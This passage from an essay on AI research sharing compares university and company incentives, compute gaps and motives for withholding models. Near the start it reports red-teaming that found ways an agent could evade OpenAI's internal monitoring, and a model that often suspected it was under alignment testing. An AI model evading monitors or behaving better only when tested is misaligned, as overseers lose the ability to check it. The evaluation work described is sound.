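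Formally, the new evaluators are freer to publish than the universities were in 2019. They can also examine things that no one could learn from a downloaded model, such as how a company supervises its own AI agents. Earlier in 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports several ways an agent could have avoided it. The researchers also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began, a gap that an academic with an ordinary account could not have discovered. OpenAI has since started to monitor every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

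Testing a finished model from outside is also becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment test in 96% of cases. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. People with access to the company's records of real use, or to the model's training, could notice the difference.

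University researchers have fewer options. Anyone can pay to use Fable 5.2 with its filters. Biologists can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, and security specialists can apply to its equivalent for hacking. Both programmes loosen the filters, but neither gives researchers the weights. A university group that wants to study a model's internals, or the hidden effects of a company's own safeguards, still has to use an open-weight model or persuade a company to give it access.

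It is practical to start with groups like METR because their staff can work inside a company for months and do little else, while academics also have to teach and publish. But a handful of organisations will ask a limited range of questions and may miss things, as OpenAI's own researchers did with GPT-3.

Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners also makes the present arrangement sound more independent than it is. A regulator chooses a bank's examiners and the bank cannot dismiss them, but Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators and agreed on the terms with them.

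## What universities and companies reward

University and company researchers submit papers to the same conferences, and many have worked in both places, but their employers give them different reasons to publish a model or keep it private. Shevlane explored these reasons in 42 interviews with 37 people between 2019 and 2021. He found many interviewees by emailing researchers who had written conference papers. Most never replied, and he suspects that those who did were unusually interested in risk or publication. Some interviewees seemed to treat him almost as a journalist and defended the field's customs. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how the incentives work than of how many researchers hold a particular view.

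| | University researchers | Company researchers |
|---|---|---|
| What earns promotion | Papers and citations | Papers in research groups, but also products and widely used software |
| Who pays for computing | Grants, governments, and companies that donate time on their machines | The employer or its investors |
| Who can stop a release | Usually only the authors | Managers, often after lawyers and publicity staff have looked at it |
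| Who loses if a rival copies the work | Hardly anyone, if the rival cites it | The company, if it sells the model |
| Who gets the blame for misuse | The authors, mostly from colleagues | The company, from the press, customers and governments |

### Vetoes, copying and blame

In 2020, Google's internal reviewers asked one of its researchers, Timnit Gebru, to hold off publishing a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper did not yet meet its academic standards. Many onlookers suspected that it wanted to suppress criticism, and Gebru left the company during the dispute. Shevlane thinks such reviews also helped companies keep risky models private. Companies can use the same veto to stop a dangerous release or an embarrassing paper, while universities have little power to stop either. Outsiders may never learn that the blocked model or paper existed.

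Copying also affects the two groups differently. A university researcher gains a citation when someone else's paper uses their method, while OpenAI stood to lose customers if somebody published an equivalent of GPT-3. Robin, from its policy team, listed ways to keep customers: faster answers, more reliable service, newer training data and improved versions of the model. But companies that sell computing can gain from copying, and Google hoped to do so when students rebuilt GPT-2 on its chips.

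Researchers commonly thought that what strangers did with their models was not part of their job. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act would have left a similar gap in the law. It put duties on a "provider", defined as someone who develops a system to sell it or put it into service. If a university group published a language model and a company built a product on it, the group would not have counted as a provider, even though it had chosen most of the training data. The version the EU adopted in 2024 covers makers of general-purpose models but exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

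Some researchers try to avoid doing harm by choosing a harmless subject. Jan, the language researcher who wanted to see GPT-3's training data, stayed out of computer vision because of face recognition. This has become harder because researchers now use the same kind of network, the Transformer, for both text and images, so a better method for one may improve the other.

### Why universities build few large models

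Cameron, of OpenAI, told Shevlane that the head of engineering at a North American university had said that universities spread their computing costs over many papers and found it very hard to put millions of dollars into something that "yields one paper". For example, if a university buys a $5 million cluster and its researchers use it to write 200 papers, the computing costs $25,000 per paper. Training GPT-3 once also cost about $5 million, by one outside estimate, and produced one paper. OpenAI could also sell access to the model, but a university group would have had only the paper.

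Large models also need more people. The paper on QANTA, a prize-winning trivia-answering system from 2014, had five authors from a few universities. GPT-3's paper had 31 authors, all at OpenAI, who trained the model on a dataset more than 20,000 times larger than QANTA's. OpenAI also had a team for making training faster.

Khal, an academic, said that when he weighed up university and company jobs in 2016, universities and companies built much the same systems, though the companies' were larger. By 2021, he said, companies could do research that was "qualitatively different from what we can do in academia". Frankie, a language researcher then moving from a non-profit laboratory to a company, said academics often wrote papers about a network designed for one task. If a very large general model could do the task anyway, "that whole class of paper goes away".

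In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues measured the gap between universities and companies using 650 models notable for their citations, historical importance or record results. They counted a model as large if the computing used to train it was in the top quarter for its time. University teams working alone built about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Company teams working alone built about 81% of the large models in 2022. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one.

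The team also compared the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021. Groups with company authors used machines about five times as powerful as those of other groups. Around 30% of the company groups had better equipment than the best-equipped university group.

Besiroglu and colleagues give other causes besides lack of money for the gap in computing between universities and companies. Several leading AI companies also sell cloud computing, so their researchers can use it free or at a discount. Universities rarely employ specialists who keep large clusters running, and academics often care less about small improvements on well-studied problems. The gap may be narrower in China, where government-sponsored laboratories provide exceptional funding and computing. This suggests governments elsewhere could narrow it too, as France did when it paid for BLOOM's computing.

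### Who writes the papers and who gets cited

Universities still write most of the papers. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected about 127,000 AI preprints posted on arXiv from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model sort them by the authors' employers. The model left more than a third of the 2025 papers unclassified, so the researchers checked a sample of 50 unclassified papers from each year by hand. If those samples were typical, university teams wrote nearly two-thirds of the papers in both 2021 and 2025, and mixed teams wrote a little over a quarter.

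They then calculated whether university and company researchers worked together as often as they would if authors formed teams at random:

$$\text{collaboration index}=\frac{\text{observed share of mixed papers}}{\text{share expected from random teams}}$$

Suppose that 80% of authors work at universities and 20% at companies. A random team of five would include authors from both with probability $1-0.8^5-0.2^5$, or about 67%. The index was well below one in every major subfield, so mixed teams were much rarer than expected by chance. But researchers mostly write with colleagues they already know, so a low score alone does not show that companies and universities are moving apart.

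Companies have become more prominent at the leading conferences. Shevlane cites figures showing that the share of papers by Fortune 500 companies rose from roughly 10% in 2000 to 30% in 2019. At NeurIPS 2020, Google's main AI research group had 178 papers, more than any university group.

Lizhen Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, analysed conference papers from 1995 to 2020. Among papers published in 2015, those by company teams were 74% more likely than those by university teams to be among the most-cited 10% five years later. The study also covered 173 notable language and vision models. Company teams produced 25 of the models from 2022, and university teams produced two.

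University papers cited more unusual combinations of works than company papers did, which is one measure of novelty. In 2020, the typical university paper scored 2.8 times as high on this measure as the typical company paper. The difference persisted after the researchers accounted for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige, though an unusual list of references does not guarantee a new idea.

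Company papers also helped other companies. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) traced the techniques behind the ten largest publicly documented language models as of June 2023. Most of the techniques they identified came from Google, OpenAI and Meta, and developers had adopted Google's most often. Google had thus given its competitors some of their most useful methods, which helps explain why it later restricted its researchers' papers. The researchers could count only disclosed techniques, so such research will become harder as companies disclose less.

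### Whether the two sets of norms are converging

In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) studied whether academics were adopting companies' habits as the two groups grew closer. The sample was 9,253 papers listed with their code on the website Papers with Code. University and other public-sector teams wrote about 80% of them, mixed teams 15% and company teams 5%.

Of the university papers, 23.2% had moved from preprint to formal publication, compared with 14.3% of the mixed papers and 4.7% of the company papers. These figures seem low for a field that publishes mainly at conferences, and Houssard describes the final stage largely as publication in a journal, so the difference between the groups is more informative than the percentages themselves. Academics need formal publications for their careers, while company researchers can be more selective.

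Companies put more work into their code than universities did, and their repositories more often included documentation and examples. Among popular projects, those with a company author had about 29 main contributors on average, compared with 17 for university projects. Academics maintained their code about as well and answered users' questions slightly faster, but Houssard concludes that they treat the code as a supplement to the paper. Universities and funders reward academics mostly for papers and citations.

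Mixed teams did best on both citations and GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. They also chose subjects similar to those of company teams. Houssard concludes that the norms of universities and companies remain distinct and that any convergence is happening through mixed teams, mostly to the companies' benefit. The data fit this conclusion, but companies may choose academic partners who would have done well anyway.

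The study does not show which group releases more, because every paper in it came with code. In Houssard's sample, university papers received more citations than papers by companies alone, which partly conflicts with the results of Lizhen Liang and colleagues. The results may differ because Liang's team compared the chances of a great success, while Houssard compared the whole range of papers.

### People who move and models that universities borrow

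About 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to companies, according to earlier research that Houssard cites. Shevlane joined DeepMind in April 2022, after drafting his dissertation but before making the final changes. When companies first hired academics, they let them keep their publishing habits. A researcher who moves to a company now may have to leave some work unpublished.

People who change employers also take unpublished knowledge with them. In late 2020, several safety researchers left OpenAI and went on to found Anthropic. Within three years, by Cottier and colleagues' estimate, Anthropic had carried out the third-largest training run then known, behind OpenAI's and Google's. Money and computing power mattered too, but Anthropic did not have to learn everything from papers. Secrecy about methods therefore probably holds back universities more than companies that can hire people who know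 those methods.

Researchers who stay at universities increasingly study models that companies built. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 20 NeurIPS papers that used or studied Google's BERT or closely related models in 2019, and 65 in 2021, about 3% of that year's papers. One doctoral student told Shevlane that this was "kind of backwards", because he would have expected academics to make the basic advances and companies to apply them. Khal saw it as a sensible division of labour, in which companies improve the systems and academics explain them.

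The division works well when academics have the weights, as they did with BERT. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, explain what can go wrong when they don't:

- **The model changes.** Between March and June 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's scores on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by up to 60%. OpenAI has since retired both of those versions of GPT-3.5.
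- **The model comes with hidden additions.** A company may add instructions, filters or a search tool. A researcher who sees a good answer cannot tell whether the model or one of these additions produced it.
- **The company supplies too little information.** A doctor who uses a model for diagnosis needs to know how confident it is. Most methods for estimating this use the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, which a chat page does not show.

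In their view, a closed model is good enough to show that something is possible, or to suggest an answer that researchers can check for themselves, such as a proof. It is unsuitable for studying how a model works inside. Researchers could in principle compare two closed models, but companies would first have to guarantee access to fixed versions and let researchers switch off the additions.

Researchers commonly use closed models, and their use is often increasing, according to surveys that Michaelov and colleagues cite. The review system for the ACL conferences tells reviewers not to demand comparisons with closed models, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of no conference with a policy on studying them. Many scientists therefore choose a closed model without having to explain why it suits their question.

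### Three explanations for withholding

A company that keeps a model private usually mentions its dangers, and critics usually suspect that it is protecting its business. The cost of training is a third possible explanation. Each leads to different expectations about what a company will share:

| Explanation | What the company would withhold | What it would release |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Work that could help someone do serious harm, even if nobody would pay for it | Harmless work, even if it helps competitors |
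| Commercial advantage | Work that competitors could use or customers would buy, even if it is harmless | Work that attracts customers or staff, even if it is risky |
| Cost of training | The most expensive models | Cheap models |

Danger best explains why organisations with no related product to sell withheld their work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, decided in 2018 to publish less because it feared its findings might speed up AI development. In 2019, Facebook, which did not sell poker software, withheld Pluribus, a poker program that played better than any human, reportedly because people could use it to cheat online. Danger is also a better explanation than the others for why Anthropic and OpenAI kept weaknesses in encryption private in 2026.

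Other decisions are hard to explain as safety measures. Google DeepMind's managers reportedly blocked papers that compared Gemini unfavourably with its competitors, though nobody could have used these comparisons as a weapon. The Fable 5 research limits applied to careful and careless developers alike, while Anthropic continued the same kind of research itself. Commercial advantage explains both decisions, although Anthropic may sincerely have believed it would do the research more safely than others.

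Companies have also released models that other people considered risky. Salesforce published CTRL while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 after training it to find security flaws. Concern about danger is consistent with these releases only if the companies thought the risk was small or the benefit to defenders was larger. Outsiders rarely know what a company believed, so they can make this explanation fit almost any case. The commercial explanation is just as flexible, because a company can hope to profit from keeping a model secret or from making it popular.

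Some cases don't show whether caution or commercial interest drove the decision. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for danger before publishing it, but the model was also weaker than one OpenAI was selling. Either motive would have favoured publishing gpt-oss and keeping the stronger model private.

Cost is the weakest of the three as a motive. Meta and DeepSeek have given away models that were expensive to train, and a comparison of chatbots costs very little to write. Cost better explains why withholding works. When few organisations can afford to train an equivalent model, its maker can decide who uses it and for what, an advantage Shevlane calls the "compute moat". Robin expected this advantage to grow, because nobody could get billions of dollars' worth of computing as a favour from a cloud company. High costs also increase a company's need for income, which strengthens its commercial reasons for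 secrecy.

All three explanations leave out fear of bad publicity, which by Cameron's account led NVIDIA to keep the weights of its Megatron model private.

OpenAI's history shows how hard it is to separate the motives. In 2015, two of its founders, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, told an interviewer that they wanted AI to be "freely available to everyone". When asked whether this would also help an evil user, Altman replied that many AI systems in many hands would probably stop the occasional bad one. By 2020, OpenAI was selling controlled access to GPT-3. In the meantime, its models had become more capable, it had taken Microsoft's money, and training had become far more expensive. Shevlane does not know what caused the change, but he suggests that new staff and worries about China's use of AI may have contributed.

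The fact that a company profits from a restriction doesn't show that the restriction is unnecessary. A company has to control who uses a model in order to charge for it, and the same control lets it cut off criminals. Shevlane acknowledges that OpenAI may have designed its system for GPT-3 mainly as a business, with protection against misuse as a bonus, but that motive would not have weakened the protection.

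Motives matter more when safety and profit favour different choices. One test is whether the company could have protected the public equally well while earning less. If so, safety alone does not explain its choice. By this test, Microsoft's exclusive licence to GPT-3 needs a commercial explanation, even if the rest of the arrangement was prudent. Motives also matter when a company asks people to trust evidence they cannot see, because a company that profits from secrecy has less reason to notice that a danger has passed.

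Academics have interests of their own. Many told Shevlane that researchers needed access to risky models to develop defences, but access would also have given them material for papers. Samwell, who worked at a large academic laboratory, thought the claim that openness produces good defences was "motivated reasoning". He pointed out that giving everyone early nuclear technology would not have produced great defences against nuclear weapons. Still, the academics' argument, like the companies', can be right even if it is self-interested. Grover, for example, detected most of the fake articles its makers tested it on.
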